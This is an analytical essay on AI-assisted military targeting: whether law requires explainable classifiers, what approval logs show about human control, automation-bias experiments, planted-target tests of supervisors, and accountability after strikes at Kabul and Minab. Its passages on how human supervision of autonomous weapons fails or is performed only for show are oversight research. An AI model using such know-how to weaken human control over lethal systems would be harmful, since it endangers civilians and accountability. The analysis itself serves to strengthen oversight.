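Wood argues that explanations are mostly useful to engineers, before a mission and after something goes wrong. An explanation is no use during an attack if nobody is watching. A supervisor who is watching won't have time to read a long explanation, and a short one may omit the factor that matters. Wood also fears that convincing explanations could persuade armed forces that anyone can supervise any system. Wood would rather have people train at length with one system, as a handler does with a dog, until they can predict its behaviour even if they can't explain it.

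These are arguments rather than measurements, but an armed force could test them. The invented force might show 60 supervisors the same 40 recorded vehicles for 15 seconds each, all labelled "launcher", ten of them wrongly. A third of the supervisors see only the image and score, a third also see a heat map, and a third see a meaningless map instead, to check whether any extra picture makes people more hesitant.

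The force has to count the right labels that supervisors reject as well as the wrong ones. Suppose supervisors without a map reject 40 per cent of the wrong labels and 10 per cent of the right ones, while those with the real map reject 55 and 25 per cent. The map seems to help people catch mistakes, but over the invented season, with its 19 wrong attacks and 45 right ones, it would have spared about seven more launchers as well as about three more lorries. If the meaningless map had the same effect, the supervisors had only become more cautious, and the force could achieve that more easily by raising the threshold.

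### Whether the law requires explanations

Kwik and Van Engers conclude that using a fully opaque AI weapon could violate the law of war. Their argument rests on four premises:

1. Commanders must foresee the effects of an attack well enough to judge whether it is lawful.
2. Nobody can adequately foresee what an opaque system will do in conditions that its testers didn't cover.
3. After a suspected violation, the state must find the cause, prevent a repetition and deal with anyone at fault.
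4. Nobody can do that without knowing why the system acted as it did.

Both sides accept that commanders must foresee effects, since the treaty refers to harm that an attack "may be expected to cause". They disagree about what foresight involves. Wood argues that a commander who can reliably predict when a weapon will work and when it won't doesn't need to know why. Holland Michel (2020), in *The Black Box, Unlocked*, a study for the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), gives the example of a drone that maps unknown tunnels. Its operators can't predict its exact actions because they don't know what it will encounter. Wood replies that this is equally true of soldiers, and that people need to be able to predict only the response to a given situation.

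The claim about untested conditions is harder to dismiss. In the Lieber Institute's *AI, the Box, and the Black* (2026), the former British air force lawyer William Boothby asks whether good test results are enough if a system may be reaching right answers for wrong reasons. Shaya's network, which did well only in familiar landscapes, is a good example of this problem. Those who favour measured reliability can answer that an ordinary test in a new landscape exposed the failure, with no explanation needed. They can add that no weapon is perfectly reliable, which Kwik and Van Engers accept, and that the law doesn't demand perfect reliability. But nobody can test every landscape. If a heat map highlights the grass, testers have reason to try different ground next, so explanations are useful even to people who trust only test results.

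Sullivan adds that commanders can hardly verify a target without knowing what information a recommendation is based on and how the system weighed it. An officer who sees the photograph, its date and its source can check a good deal without knowing how the system weighed them. At Minab, knowing the age of the intelligence would have helped the planners far more than knowing how Maven ranked the site.

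The duty to investigate is the strongest reason to require explanations. If the same classifier is used in hundreds of munitions, the force has to know what the classifier got wrong before it can prevent another strike on a pipe lorry. Kwik and Van Engers also warn that opacity could protect people from blame, because users could say they could not have foreseen the result. Boothby similarly contrasts machines with people, whose errors others can identify, understand and learn from. The false memories of the Vincennes crew show that he somewhat overstates how easily others can do this.

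Engineers can find that the pipes raised the score by 0.39, and check whether retraining with photographs of pipe lorries removes the fault, without understanding every number in the network. If an investigation needs no more explanation than that, most image classifiers are not fully opaque, provided the force has kept the software and the images. A weapon that exploded after its classifier had kept learning in flight would be much closer to the kind that Kwik and Van Engers think unlawful.

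A later chapter, *Performance or Explainability?* (2023), argues that the law sets a minimum for both performance and explainability, and that performance should take priority once a system meets both. Under that rule, a force could choose a more accurate but more opaque classifier only if reviewers could still explain its mistakes well enough to meet the legal minimum.

Nobody has settled how comprehensible an identification must be. UNIDIR's *Mystery Machines* (2020), which announced Holland Michel's study, noted that it was unclear how anyone could measure or enforce a threshold. In June 2026 Boothby was still proposing that states set thresholds, with higher ones for more dangerous uses. For the invented munition, a sensible minimum would be that independent engineers can use the stored images and software to find out which features of a vehicle changed the decision. A force could check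 this before the first mission by asking the engineers to explain a few known mistakes from testing.

### Writing the legal tests as explicit rules

Some researchers try to design recognition systems that are easier to explain without making them perform worse. *An Interpretable Two-Stage Feature Decomposition Method for Deep Learning-based SAR ATR* (2025) describes a radar recognition network that breaks its internal features down into approximations of the parts of a vehicle that reflect radar strongly. An engineer can compare these approximations with the real vehicle.

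Kwik, Zurek and van Engers, in *Designing International Humanitarian Law into military autonomous devices*, propose a hybrid that nobody has built. Neural networks would handle perception and predict the results of each possible attack. Separate, readable rules would then apply the legal tests. For proportionality, the system would estimate the civilian harm (IH) and the military advantage (MA) and allow an attack only if

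IH / MA ≤ p

where p is the highest acceptable ratio.

Suppose the system mistakes a lorry carrying pipes for a launcher and estimates an advantage of 8 and a harm of 1, with p set at 0.5. The ratio of harm to advantage is 0.125, which is below p, so the attack passes. But destroying the lorry brings no military advantage, so no harm to its driver could be proportionate. A lawyer reading the log can see that the rule worked as written and that the mistake came from the networks that supplied the numbers.

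The rule is only as comprehensible as its inputs. Kwik and colleagues propose having people rate example outcomes for military advantage and civilian harm, then training a model to predict such ratings for new cases. A judge could follow the rule's division but not see why the model rated the advantage 8. Many lawyers would reject the number altogether. Sullivan notes that Germany considers abstract calculations of military advantage impossible, and Kwik and colleagues acknowledge that commanders' assessments are usually qualitative and subjective.

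Written rules make it easier to find legal mistakes in the design. The proposal includes a rule for minimizing civilian harm, which selects the option with the lowest ratio of harm to advantage. Suppose one bomb offers an advantage of 10 and a harm of 2, and a smaller bomb offers an advantage of 8 and a harm of 1.8. The rule selects the larger bomb, because 0.2 is less than 0.225, although the smaller one would cause less civilian harm and provide most of the advantage. A military lawyer could object to that rule before anyone used the weapon. If a network had learned to make the same choice from examples, the lawyer might discover it only after a strike.

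## What records show about human approval

When people doubt a machine's identification, armed forces often reply that a person approved it. Lyngaas reports in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* that the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told senators "humans make decisions" and AI was not making lethal ones. In September 2026 Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, told the US House of Representatives' Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control," according to Military Times. Mysyshyn said that in many cases the person who presses it may lack the information, time or ability to challenge the software's recommendation.

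Both could be right, because Hegseth was describing who has the authority to order a strike, while Mysyshyn was asking whether that person can use that authority.

### What an approval can mean

An "approved" entry shows that somebody using a particular account pressed a button. Whether a person controlled the strike depends on several other factors, each of which leaves different evidence.

| | What it means | Traces a reviewer could use |
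| --- | --- | --- |
| Formal authority | The rules allowed this person to refuse | Orders, duty rosters and login records |
| Opportunity to intervene | A refusal would have taken effect in time | When the alert appeared, how long an abort takes, and how many other alerts were open |
| Information available | The person could see enough to judge the target | A copy of the screen, with the dates and sources of the items behind it |
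| Actual judgement | The person considered whether the object was a target and reached a view | Items opened, queries made, time spent on each, notes and past refusals |

Formal authority is the easiest aspect of human approval to document. A Pentagon official told Lyngaas that responsibility for the lawful use of AI rests with the human operator and the chain of command. That establishes who must answer for a strike, but not how carefully they considered it.

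Directive 3000.09 requires weapon designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment". It does not define "appropriate", and the United States again declined to accept fixed thresholds at the Geneva talks in March 2026, according to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained*. A House committee wants to extend the directive beyond weapons to mission planning, Air & Space Forces Magazine reports in *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*.

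War on the Rocks describes a "triage trap", in which software determines which options a commander sees. Auditors therefore need the list of lower-ranked candidates as well as a copy of the screen.

Actual judgement is the hardest thing to establish from a log. The September hearing opened with a case from Kirkuk, Iraq, in 2004, when the American squad leader Nick Ellison came across two young men firing a machine gun from a car. Ellison saw panic in one man's face and ordered his soldiers to hold fire. The men were celebrating their brother's wedding. A log of that patrol would probably have included the gunfire and the order, but only Ellison could have explained why he gave it. According to War on the Rocks, reviewers of a mistaken American strike in Kabul in 2021 reconstructed both what the analysts saw and what they assumed. Logs rarely include assumptions, so reviewers have to ask the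 people involved, preferably within days, before their memories change as those of the Vincennes crew did.

### The supervisor's 15 seconds

The log of the lorry strike contains an alert and no abort. The supervisor may have agreed with the munition, may still have been deciding, or may have been looking at something else. Suppose the force also kept a log of the supervisor's console:

| Seconds before impact | Event |
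| --- | --- |
| 15.0 | The munition sends the alert |
| 13.6 | The alert appears on the supervisor's screen |
| 9.1 | The supervisor closes another munition's alert and opens this one |
| 5.8 | The supervisor opens the latest full camera frame, which shows the irrigation ditches |
| 2.5 | Last moment at which an abort could still stop the attack |
| 0 | Impact |

The alert was on the screen for 11.1 seconds while an abort was still possible. The supervisor had it open for 6.6 of those seconds and could see the lorry's surroundings in the full frame for 3.3. Opening the full frame is good evidence that the supervisor was checking the identification, but it doesn't show what they concluded.

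An "agree" button would remove some of the ambiguity. The force could also make the munition circle until somebody pressed the button, so that it would not hit the lorry if the supervisor was distracted. The munition would then no longer be an autonomous weapon system.

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) asks Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force, with waivers and exceptions. The lorry strike would meet this minimum if the clock started when the alert was sent or when the supervisor opened it, but not if it started when the supervisor could see the ditches. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing artificial intelligence in the military domain* (2026), a joint statement by campaign groups, asks instead that the speed and scale of operations stay within people's cognitive capacities. That is a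 better standard, but checking it requires more than timing the decision.

Workload matters as well as time, and published averages can mislead. War on the Rocks calculates that a thousand strikes in 24 hours leave about 86 seconds for each targeting decision. This average holds only if one team makes all the decisions, one after another. Twenty teams working in parallel would have nearly half an hour for each.

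In Ukraine, the Avengers software can identify up to 12,000 enemy assets a week from drone and camera feeds, and people validate the targets, according to The Cipher Brief's *Human vs Machine*. Over a 40-hour week, 30 analysts sharing that number would have six minutes for each asset, and five analysts would have one minute. A reviewer therefore needs to know how many targets were in the officer's queue that day.

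### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output more readily than its reliability justifies. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject output that deserves trust.

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants learned to tell their own side's aircraft from the enemy's by features such as wing and tail shape. They then classified ten pictures, with 7 or 10 seconds for each. After most answers, they received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The recommendations were right or wrong at random.

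Participants changed their answers 23 per cent of the time. When the advice came from AI, the estimated probability of switching was 20 per cent for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI. It rose to 25 per cent for those with a little more and fell to 16 per cent for those with the most. These figures include switches from wrong answers to right ones, so they measure the influence of advice, not just bias. Participants averaged only 2.65 right out of 5 untimed practice pictures, hardly better than guessing, so taking advice was often sensible.

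In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 participants from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. On the easier pictures, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 per cent of rounds, against 9.0 per cent for the civilians. Those are percentages of all rounds, including those in which the advice was right. For rounds with wrong advice, the rates estimated with the study's statistical model are 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for civilians.

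The study also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of rounds. This figure seems to overstate their distrust. The cadets saw 1,180 of the easier pictures and received AI advice on about 44 per cent of them, or roughly 519. That is close to the study's total of 516, so the total appears to include rounds in which the advice matched the participant's first answer. If so, a cadet who answered correctly at first and kept that answer would count as having rejected correct advice.

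The cadets' resistance to wrong advice is more convincing, though it may not come from military training. They were better at the task, getting 77 per cent of practice pictures right against 52 per cent for the comparison group. The model adjusts for this difference, but it can't adjust for AI becoming much more familiar in the three years between the surveys.

An older experiment found far more deference. Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, showed 135 people a rapid series of images, each marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. Participants then had to remember which symbol one of the images had carried, and a robot gave a random opinion. When it disagreed with them, participants reversed their identification 58.3 per cent of the time, and their accuracy fell from 72.1 to 53.8 per cent.

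The difference probably arose because the cadets could compare the aircraft with a guide, while Holbrook's participants had nothing left to check. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer more when an output is harder to verify. If other officers can't tell pipes from launch tubes in the image on the supervisor's screen, the supervisor was in much the same position as Holbrook's participants.

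Expertise seems to reduce automation bias. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of this bias and four without. The four without it all used experts doing tasks that resembled their own work. Many of the other nine used online workers with little reason to try hard.

The effect of time pressure is less clear. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment with pathologists, time pressure did not make automation bias more frequent but seemed to make the resulting errors worse.

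In the aircraft and drone experiments, participants gave their own answer before they saw the advice, and had to change it to follow a wrong recommendation. In the lorry strike, the supervisor saw the label "launcher" first and could accept it by doing nothing. This difference probably matters. A force that uses decision-support software could copy the experiments by asking officers to label each picture before the system's label appears. The log would then contain a judgement that the system had not influenced.

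### Planting known non-targets

A force can test its supervisors directly in training or simulation by showing them vehicles that the software has wrongly labelled "launcher" and counting how many they reject. This is stronger evidence than the rejection rate from real missions, which also depends on how often the software is wrong. A crew that rejects 2 per cent of alerts may be excellent if only 2 per cent are wrong, but in the invented season 19 of the 64 strikes hit the wrong vehicle.

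*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3 per cent of the scans correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5 per cent when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figure fell from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent. Expertise therefore reduces the influence of wrong suggestions but does not remove it, even on a familiar task.

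Suppose the invented force plants 20 pipe lorries in a simulation and the supervisors reject 12, or 60 per cent. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 36 to 81 per cent, so the force can't tell whether its supervisors catch most wrong labels or fewer than half. The range assumes the cases are independent, and they aren't if one inattentive supervisor saw most of them.

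As in the test of heat maps, the simulation must also contain real launchers, to expose supervisors who reject nearly everything. The planted vehicles should be ones that the classifier mistakes for launchers, since obvious errors, such as a bus, are too easy to reject. They should also be rare, because people who see a wrong label in almost every third case, as Dratsch's radiologists did, may become more suspicious than they would be at work. At one planted lorry in every 50 alerts, a test with 20 of them takes 1,000 alerts. Mysyshyn told the commission that tests should use realistic time pressure and check whether operators can interrupt the system. For the lorry, that means using the same console and radio delay as in the mission, with other munitions competing for the supervisor's attention.

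Reviewers can compare the test result with the mission logs. If the supervisors had caught 60 per cent of wrong alerts during the season, the 19 wrong strikes would be the 40 per cent they missed, and the logs should contain about 28 justified aborts. If the logs contain only three aborts, the supervisors caught at most 3 wrong alerts out of 22, or 14 per cent. In that case, the simulation was probably much easier than the real work.

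A planted-target test measures how well supervision works in general, so it can't show whether this supervisor looked properly at this lorry. It is more useful for judging the commander who approved the mission. If the commander relied on supervisors to stop mistakes and had a report that they missed four in ten, the reviewer should ask what else was supposed to stop the ones they missed.

### Quick approvals and clicks for show

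An officer who approves a target in five seconds may have studied it for a week, so the length of an approval alone doesn't show how carefully the target was considered. Kahn and colleagues also think that early reports of approvals within seconds for Lavender's targets were probably wrong. A reviewer should count all the earlier work on the target, including meetings, files opened on previous days and checks by colleagues. The lorry's supervisor could not have done such work, because the munition's camera first recorded the vehicle 41 seconds before the strike.

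How long staff study a target matters less than what they check it against. Staff had reviewed the Minab site several times over the years, and Pentagon investigators reportedly counted excessive reliance on Maven among the causes of the strike, according to Common Dreams' *Rights Groups Call for UN Member States to Back Treaty*. A bill described in Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026) would make commanders verify AI-generated targets against a source that does not use AI. A reviewer could then look up the source, its date and who opened it. But the outdated database entry for the school could have counted as a non-AI source, so the second source also needs to be recent and independent of the first.

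People who know the software is logging them may click to look careful. Suppose supervisors opened the full frame for 40 per cent of alerts before the force announced the logging and for 95 per cent afterwards, but rejected only 12 of 20 planted lorries both before and after. The extra clicks would have had no visible benefit, although a test of that size could miss a modest one. The timing of clicks is also evidence, since a supervisor who opens every frame for exactly one second, whether the picture is clear or doubtful, is probably not examining it.

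The force can weaken the incentive by not grading anyone on clicks. If it grades people on the simulation instead, opening more windows won't improve their results unless they also look at what is in them.

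## The evidence that accountability requires

How useful a record is depends on what someone needs to establish with it. A log showing that the supervisor opened the full camera frame could be useful in a training session, a disciplinary hearing or a criminal trial. It might be all a training instructor needs, but it would leave most of a criminal case unproved.

### Four proceedings

| Proceeding | What somebody must show | Standard of proof | State of mind | Records that help most |
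| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Internal learning | What went wrong and what would prevent a repetition | None fixed, since a likely cause is enough to act on | Irrelevant | Mission log, replays, frank interviews |
| Discipline | A particular person broke an order, rule or duty | Often "more likely than not", though some forces require more before they punish anyone | Carelessness is often enough | Orders, training records, console log |
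| State responsibility | Somebody whose conduct counts as the state's broke an international rule | The judges must be convinced, and more firmly for graver charges | Only what the broken rule itself requires | Planning file, test reports, legal advice |
| Criminal trial | A particular person committed every element of a defined crime | Beyond reasonable doubt | Intent or knowledge, though some courts accept recklessness | Evidence of what that person knew, with a sound chain of custody |

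The learning review of the lorry case is almost finished, because engineers have a likely cause and a way to test it. For that review, nobody has to prove why the data team left pipes out of the training images.

A disciplinary case against the supervisor looks weak, because the full frame was on the screen for only 3.3 seconds before it was too late to abort. The case against the targeting officer who lowered the threshold is stronger if the force's rules required a new test after any such change. The lack of a test report would then be the main evidence against that officer.

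A state can be responsible even if no one person knew all the relevant facts. The test unit knew about the desert tests and the planner knew about the farms. Both belong to the armed force, so a tribunal can ask why the force never put the two facts together. The manufacturer's knowledge does not automatically count as the state's, so it matters whether the project office received a list of what the training images showed.

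A criminal court would ask what an individual knew. Suppose an engineer had warned that about three in ten strikes over farmland would hit lorries, and the mission commander opened the warning the day before the flight. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted recklessness for unlawful attacks on civilians, so knowingly taking that risk might have met its standard. The International Criminal Court (ICC) generally requires intent and knowledge. Its judges have interpreted knowledge of a consequence as awareness that it is virtually certain, and a 30 per cent risk is far below that.

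But if the commander approved ten flights, and each ended in a strike with a 30 per cent chance of hitting a lorry, the chance that at least one would hit a lorry was 1 − 0.7^10, or 97 per cent. It is unclear whether a court would consider each flight separately or the decision to fly all ten. The prosecutor would also need evidence beyond the record that the file was opened, such as the commander's reply or a witness to the briefing.

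Good records can also clear people. In September 2009 a German colonel, Georg Klein, ordered American aircraft to bomb two stolen fuel tankers near Kunduz, Afghanistan, killing dozens of people, many of them civilians. German prosecutors closed the case because Klein had believed that only insurgents were there. In *Hanan v. Germany* (2021), the European Court of Human Rights found the investigation adequate, partly because investigators had immediately secured radio recordings and infrared images that supported Klein's account.

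The four proceedings can also interfere with each other, since witnesses say less when a prosecutor may read their statements. To address this, the US Air Force runs two investigations after crashes. A safety board can promise witnesses confidentiality, while a separate board produces a report for the public and the courts. Both boards receive the flight data. In the lorry case, the force could likewise give the mission log to every proceeding and keep the crew's confidential remarks within the learning review.

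### Duties to investigate

The Geneva Conventions require states to search for people suspected of the gravest violations, try them or hand them over to another state, and suppress all other violations. Additional Protocol I adds that commanders must report breaches and, where appropriate, start disciplinary or criminal proceedings. The treaties do not explain how to investigate. Marta Bo and Laura Bruun point out in Just Security that states therefore largely decide what evidence to collect and when it is enough.

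Three documents offer guidance, though none of them binds states. In 2019, the ICRC and the Geneva Academy, a law institute, published guidelines on investigating violations of the law of war. Under these guidelines, forces should record their operations even when nothing has gone wrong. After an incident, the commander at the scene should preserve evidence and report what happened, and someone must decide whether it needs a criminal or an administrative investigation. Criminal investigations should be independent, impartial, thorough, prompt, and as open as security allows.

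The Minnesota Protocol, which the UN revised in 2016, covers potentially unlawful deaths. It calls for an assessment that includes the accuracy of the targeting when an attack appears to have caused casualties, and it requires a full investigation when there are reasonable grounds to suspect a war crime. Under the protocol, investigators should document every stage in the handling of evidence, from the scene to the court, and families should be able to take part in the investigation and obtain information.

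The Berkeley Protocol of 2020 covers digital material that anyone can find, such as videos on social media. Because posts disappear, investigators should save the page, its address, the time they captured it and a hash of the file.

For the lorry, promptness matters most in the first hours. Staff should stop the routine deletion of console logs and copy the launcher's data. The officer who lowered the threshold should have no say in who investigates. Suppose a technician copies and hashes the data at 14:10, but nobody records who held the copy between 15:00 and 19:00. The gap does little harm if the hash still matches and the military police had received it by 14:30. A piece of pipe cannot be hashed, so the same gap in its custody record would let a defence lawyer suggest that somebody had planted it in the wreck.

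When the enemy holds a site, investigators often can't reach it, and outside photographs and witnesses become more important. But enemy control does not explain why the American assessors in Khan's archive almost never visited a site, since reporters reached dozens.

### What AI makes easier and harder to prove

Bo and Bruun distinguish collecting evidence from assessing it. The computers that run AI systems can log what the systems do, so investigators may have far more evidence to collect than after an ordinary firefight. In Ukraine, software has also helped record and translate Russian military conversations. Some systems are opaque, which can reduce this advantage.

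Assessment is harder. An investigator has to decide whether the harm was a risk that the attacker foresaw and the law permitted, an accident that nobody could reasonably have foreseen, or something that people should have foreseen and prevented. The user of an autonomous weapon may not know when, where or against whom it will use force. Decisions also happen earlier and involve more people, including programmers and engineers, so it is less clear who was supposed to know what.

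How foreseeable the lorry strike was depends on how specifically one describes it. A defence lawyer will point out that nobody could have predicted that the munition would hit this vehicle at that moment. A prosecutor will point out that anyone who knew both the training images and the valley could have predicted that it would eventually hit some lorry with a tubular load.

Earlier incidents are the best evidence of whether a mistake was foreseeable. After the first strike on a lorry carrying pipes, the force might plausibly call the mistake unforeseeable. After the fifth, it could say so only if it had not kept track of the earlier strikes, and that failure may itself breach the duty to take precautions. Every honest post-mission review therefore makes the next mistake harder to excuse, which gives a force a reason to avoid reviews unless courts and inspectors treat their absence as a fault.

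Bo and Bruun expect harmful incidents with AI to come more often from systemic failures, such as poor training or inadequate testing, than from one person's bad intent. They want states to investigate these failures as breaches by the state, as well as looking for war criminals. The lorry example fits this account well. The force can make roles easier to assess by writing down, before the mission, who must check the training data, the terrain and the threshold.

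### Is there a responsibility gap?

Some philosophers think there may be nobody to blame for what an autonomous weapon does. The best-known version of this argument is Robert Sparrow's *Killer Robots* (2007). Sparrow argues that it is fair to hold people responsible only for what they could control or predict. He argues that neither the programmers nor the commander can control or predict the choices of a sufficiently autonomous weapon, and that punishing a machine makes no sense. He also thinks a just war requires somebody to be responsible for each death, so he concludes that using such weapons would be wrong.

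Sparrow was writing about machines far more independent than the invented munition, whose tendency to attack lorries carrying pipes was easy to discover by testing. For weapons like this munition, the gap depends less on whether anyone could have predicted the harm than on whether the law imposes consequences for failing to predict it.

One common reply relies on command responsibility. Under the ICC's treaty, military commanders can be guilty if they knew or should have known that forces under their control were committing crimes and did not take reasonable measures to prevent or punish those crimes. This doctrine does not fit the lorry case because it requires a subordinate who committed a crime, and a munition cannot commit one. Prosecutors could still charge the commander directly, as they would for an artillery strike, but they would have to prove the commander's own intent or knowledge,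 and carelessness is usually not enough.

State responsibility is broader than individual criminal responsibility because it doesn't require any individual to be guilty. Additional Protocol I makes a party to a conflict responsible for everything members of its armed forces do, and liable to pay compensation for violations if the case demands it. But compensation requires a violation, so if the force did everything feasible, the party owes the driver's family nothing under this rule.

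Families also struggle to find a court that will hear them. Relatives of people killed on Iran Air Flight 655 sued the United States and companies that had helped build the Aegis system. An American appeals court dismissed the case in *Koohi v. United States* (1992) because US law bars such claims over combat activities, and the court extended this protection to the companies. In 1996, eight years after the shootdown, the United States agreed in a settlement with Iran's government to pay $61.8 million to the families of the 248 Iranian victims, without accepting legal liability.

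The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof has proposed "war torts", under which a state would have to pay for serious harm from autonomous weapons even when nobody was at fault. The driver's family would then only need to show that the munition destroyed the lorry. The objection is that a state might treat the payments as the price of using unreliable weapons, so compensation could not replace an investigation.

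Developers also have duties, but they are hard to hold criminally liable. In *Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Bo, Bruun and Boulanin (2022) find it unclear when a developer's acts would count as taking part in a war crime. The munition's data team did not know about the farmland, so a criminal case against them would be hopeless.

A purchase contract can impose more useful duties, such as disclosing what the training data lack. One model is *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), a case about a military helicopter in which the US Supreme Court protected contractors from claims over a defective design if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the product met them, and the contractor warned of dangers that it knew about and the government did not. A reviewer could apply the last condition to the lorry by asking for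 the document in which the contractor told the project office about the missing pipes.

The gap is therefore real but narrower than Sparrow suggests. It is widest in criminal law, where careless people often escape punishment for harm they did not intend, whether a person or a weapon system identifies the target.

### The Kabul strike of 2021

On 29 August 2021, three days after a suicide bomber killed 13 American service members and about 170 Afghans at Kabul airport, a US drone fired a missile at a white Toyota in a family's courtyard. The strike killed Zemari Ahmadi, who worked for an American aid group, and nine of his relatives. Seven of the dead were children. American personnel had watched the car for about eight hours and mistaken the water containers in it for explosives. As far as is publicly known, people, rather than software, made this identification.

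US Central Command announced that the strike had removed an imminent threat and that large secondary explosions indicated that the car had contained explosives. General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, called it a "righteous strike". On 10 September the New York Times published an investigation based on interviews, a visit to the house and security camera footage from the aid group's office. The footage showed Ahmadi and colleagues loading water. A week later, the head of Central Command admitted that the strike had been a tragic mistake.

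The military had the drone footage all along. Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, reviewed it and found that a child was visible two minutes before the launch, though hard to notice in real time. He blamed confirmation bias, mistakes in execution and poor communication, but found no violation of law. In December the Pentagon announced that it would not punish anyone.

Central Command documents that the New York Times obtained through a lawsuit and published in January 2023 showed that within minutes of the strike, analysts suspected it had killed civilians, and within about three hours they assessed that at least three children were dead. The early public statements were therefore wrong even though the military's own records indicated civilian deaths, and the security cameras mattered because they belonged to someone outside the military.

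The review produced useful lessons, including a recommendation that someone challenge the team's assumptions before a strike. The decision not to punish anyone is harder to judge because Said's full report stayed secret. When many people each make small mistakes, there may be no individual who deserves punishment. But outsiders had to take the military's word that this was true here, only three months after it had given a false account of the same strike.

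### How the UN mission reached its finding on Minab

After the Minab strike, too, the first official account was wrong. President Trump blamed Iran, although some Pentagon staff knew within hours that the United States was responsible, according to Hindustan Times, citing Bloomberg. The UN's investigators had to work without American records. The UN Human Rights Council created their fact-finding mission in 2022 to investigate abuses in Iran, and its mandate includes preserving evidence, according to its March report (UN Fact-Finding Mission on Iran, 2026). The investigators wrote to Washington three times and got no reply, according to Shalev's newsletter report, *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (2026).

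The mission's September report relied on interviews with 73 people, satellite images, photographs, videos and information from experts and credible organisations, according to The Korea Times' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* (2026). The report also covers Iran's crackdown on protesters, so probably fewer than 73 people spoke about Minab.

The investigators attributed the strike to the United States largely because of the weapon, since only the United States used Tomahawks in this war. Truthout's *UN Inquiry Finds US Strike on Minab, Iran, That Killed 123 Children* explains that they inferred the school was the intended point of impact because missiles hit it more than once. They found no evidence of military use and considered the building clearly identifiable as a school. Amnesty International's *Amnesty’s research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (2026)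 describes a satellite image from December 2025 that shows people in front of the building and fresh paint on its walls and grounds.

These conclusions are well supported. The head of Central Command, Admiral Brad Cooper, also told Congress that the school strike matched an American strike and American munitions. Prospect's *The US missile attack on a school in Minab* (2026) reports that missiles hit 13 selected structures in the area, 12 of them inside the Revolutionary Guard compound. That pattern makes a stray missile an unlikely explanation.

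What the planners knew is much less certain. The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* quotes the mission's conclusion that the United States directed the strikes "while being aware of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object". The mission based this partly on the failure to verify the target. It also cited public statements by Trump and Hegseth that dismissed legal obligations, according to The Indian Express' *A UN mission says the US likely committed war crimes in Iran*. These statements are evidence about policy, but they do not show what a particular planner knew about a particular building. A planner who trusted an old database entry may not have been aware of any risk.

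Accounts of the intelligence also differ. The mission reported that the United States had information that a senior Iranian commander was at the site, while the officials who spoke to the Los Angeles Times described an outdated entry. Both could be true if planners believed the commander was in what they took to be a Revolutionary Guard building. The target file would settle this, but the Pentagon has not released it.

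Opinio Juris' *The Iran IIFFM's Unconvincing War Crimes Analysis* (2026) rejects the mission's reasoning on war crimes, and Rona (2026), in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission's Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, thinks the mission could have made a more convincing case. One difficulty is that the mission chose the crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. The usual example is firing into a town without aiming at anything military, but these missiles hit the building they were aimed at. One can argue in the mission's favour that people who do not check what a building is have not really directed the attack at a military objective. Bo and colleagues note that international law has no agreed definition of this crime.

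Bo also commented on Minab in March, in the Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* (2026). Bo explained that failing to take precautions is not a war crime in itself, but that a gross failure to verify a target can be evidence of intent, knowledge or recklessness. Bo thought the failures at Minab were so obvious that the planners could hardly deny at least accepting the risk. That inference would be stronger if the target file showed that the planners had seen a recent image.

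"Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal trial requires. It means the evidence gives the allegation a credible basis and justifies further investigation, according to SABC News' *US may have committed 'war crimes' in Iran*. The mission is not a court, and it named the United States rather than a guilty individual. It noted that it had neither American replies nor the full results of the American inquiry. The White House dismissed the Human Rights Council's work as "unserious nonsense", and the State Department said it gave the findings no credibility, according to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. Neither response, as reported, offered a different account of the strike.

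The American inquiry could go further. Prospect reports that the military raised it to a "15-6" investigation, which can lead to disciplinary sanctions. Its investigators can question planners and open the databases, although they work for the institution that carried out the strike.

### Who may see the records

A military prosecutor with a security clearance can usually see more evidence than anyone else, but depends on the force to disclose which records exist. Courts can examine secret evidence in closed hearings where national law allows it. In the United States, the government can invoke the state secrets privilege to keep evidence out of a civil case, which sometimes ends the case. International courts can rely more on inference when records are withheld. In the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949, about mines in Albanian waters, the International Court of Justice allowed this because Albania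 alone controlled the area where evidence would be found. A tribunal could apply the same reasoning to a force that will not produce its mission logs.

Contractors hold some of the most important records. Bo argues that platforms such as Maven let planners choose which data to use and can flag old data. If planners gave the platform outdated information, the failure to configure it properly could itself breach the duty to take precautions. To check this, an investigator needs the settings from the day of the mission and evidence of what the flags displayed. As with training data, access will probably depend on the contract, which should also specify how long the company must keep these records.

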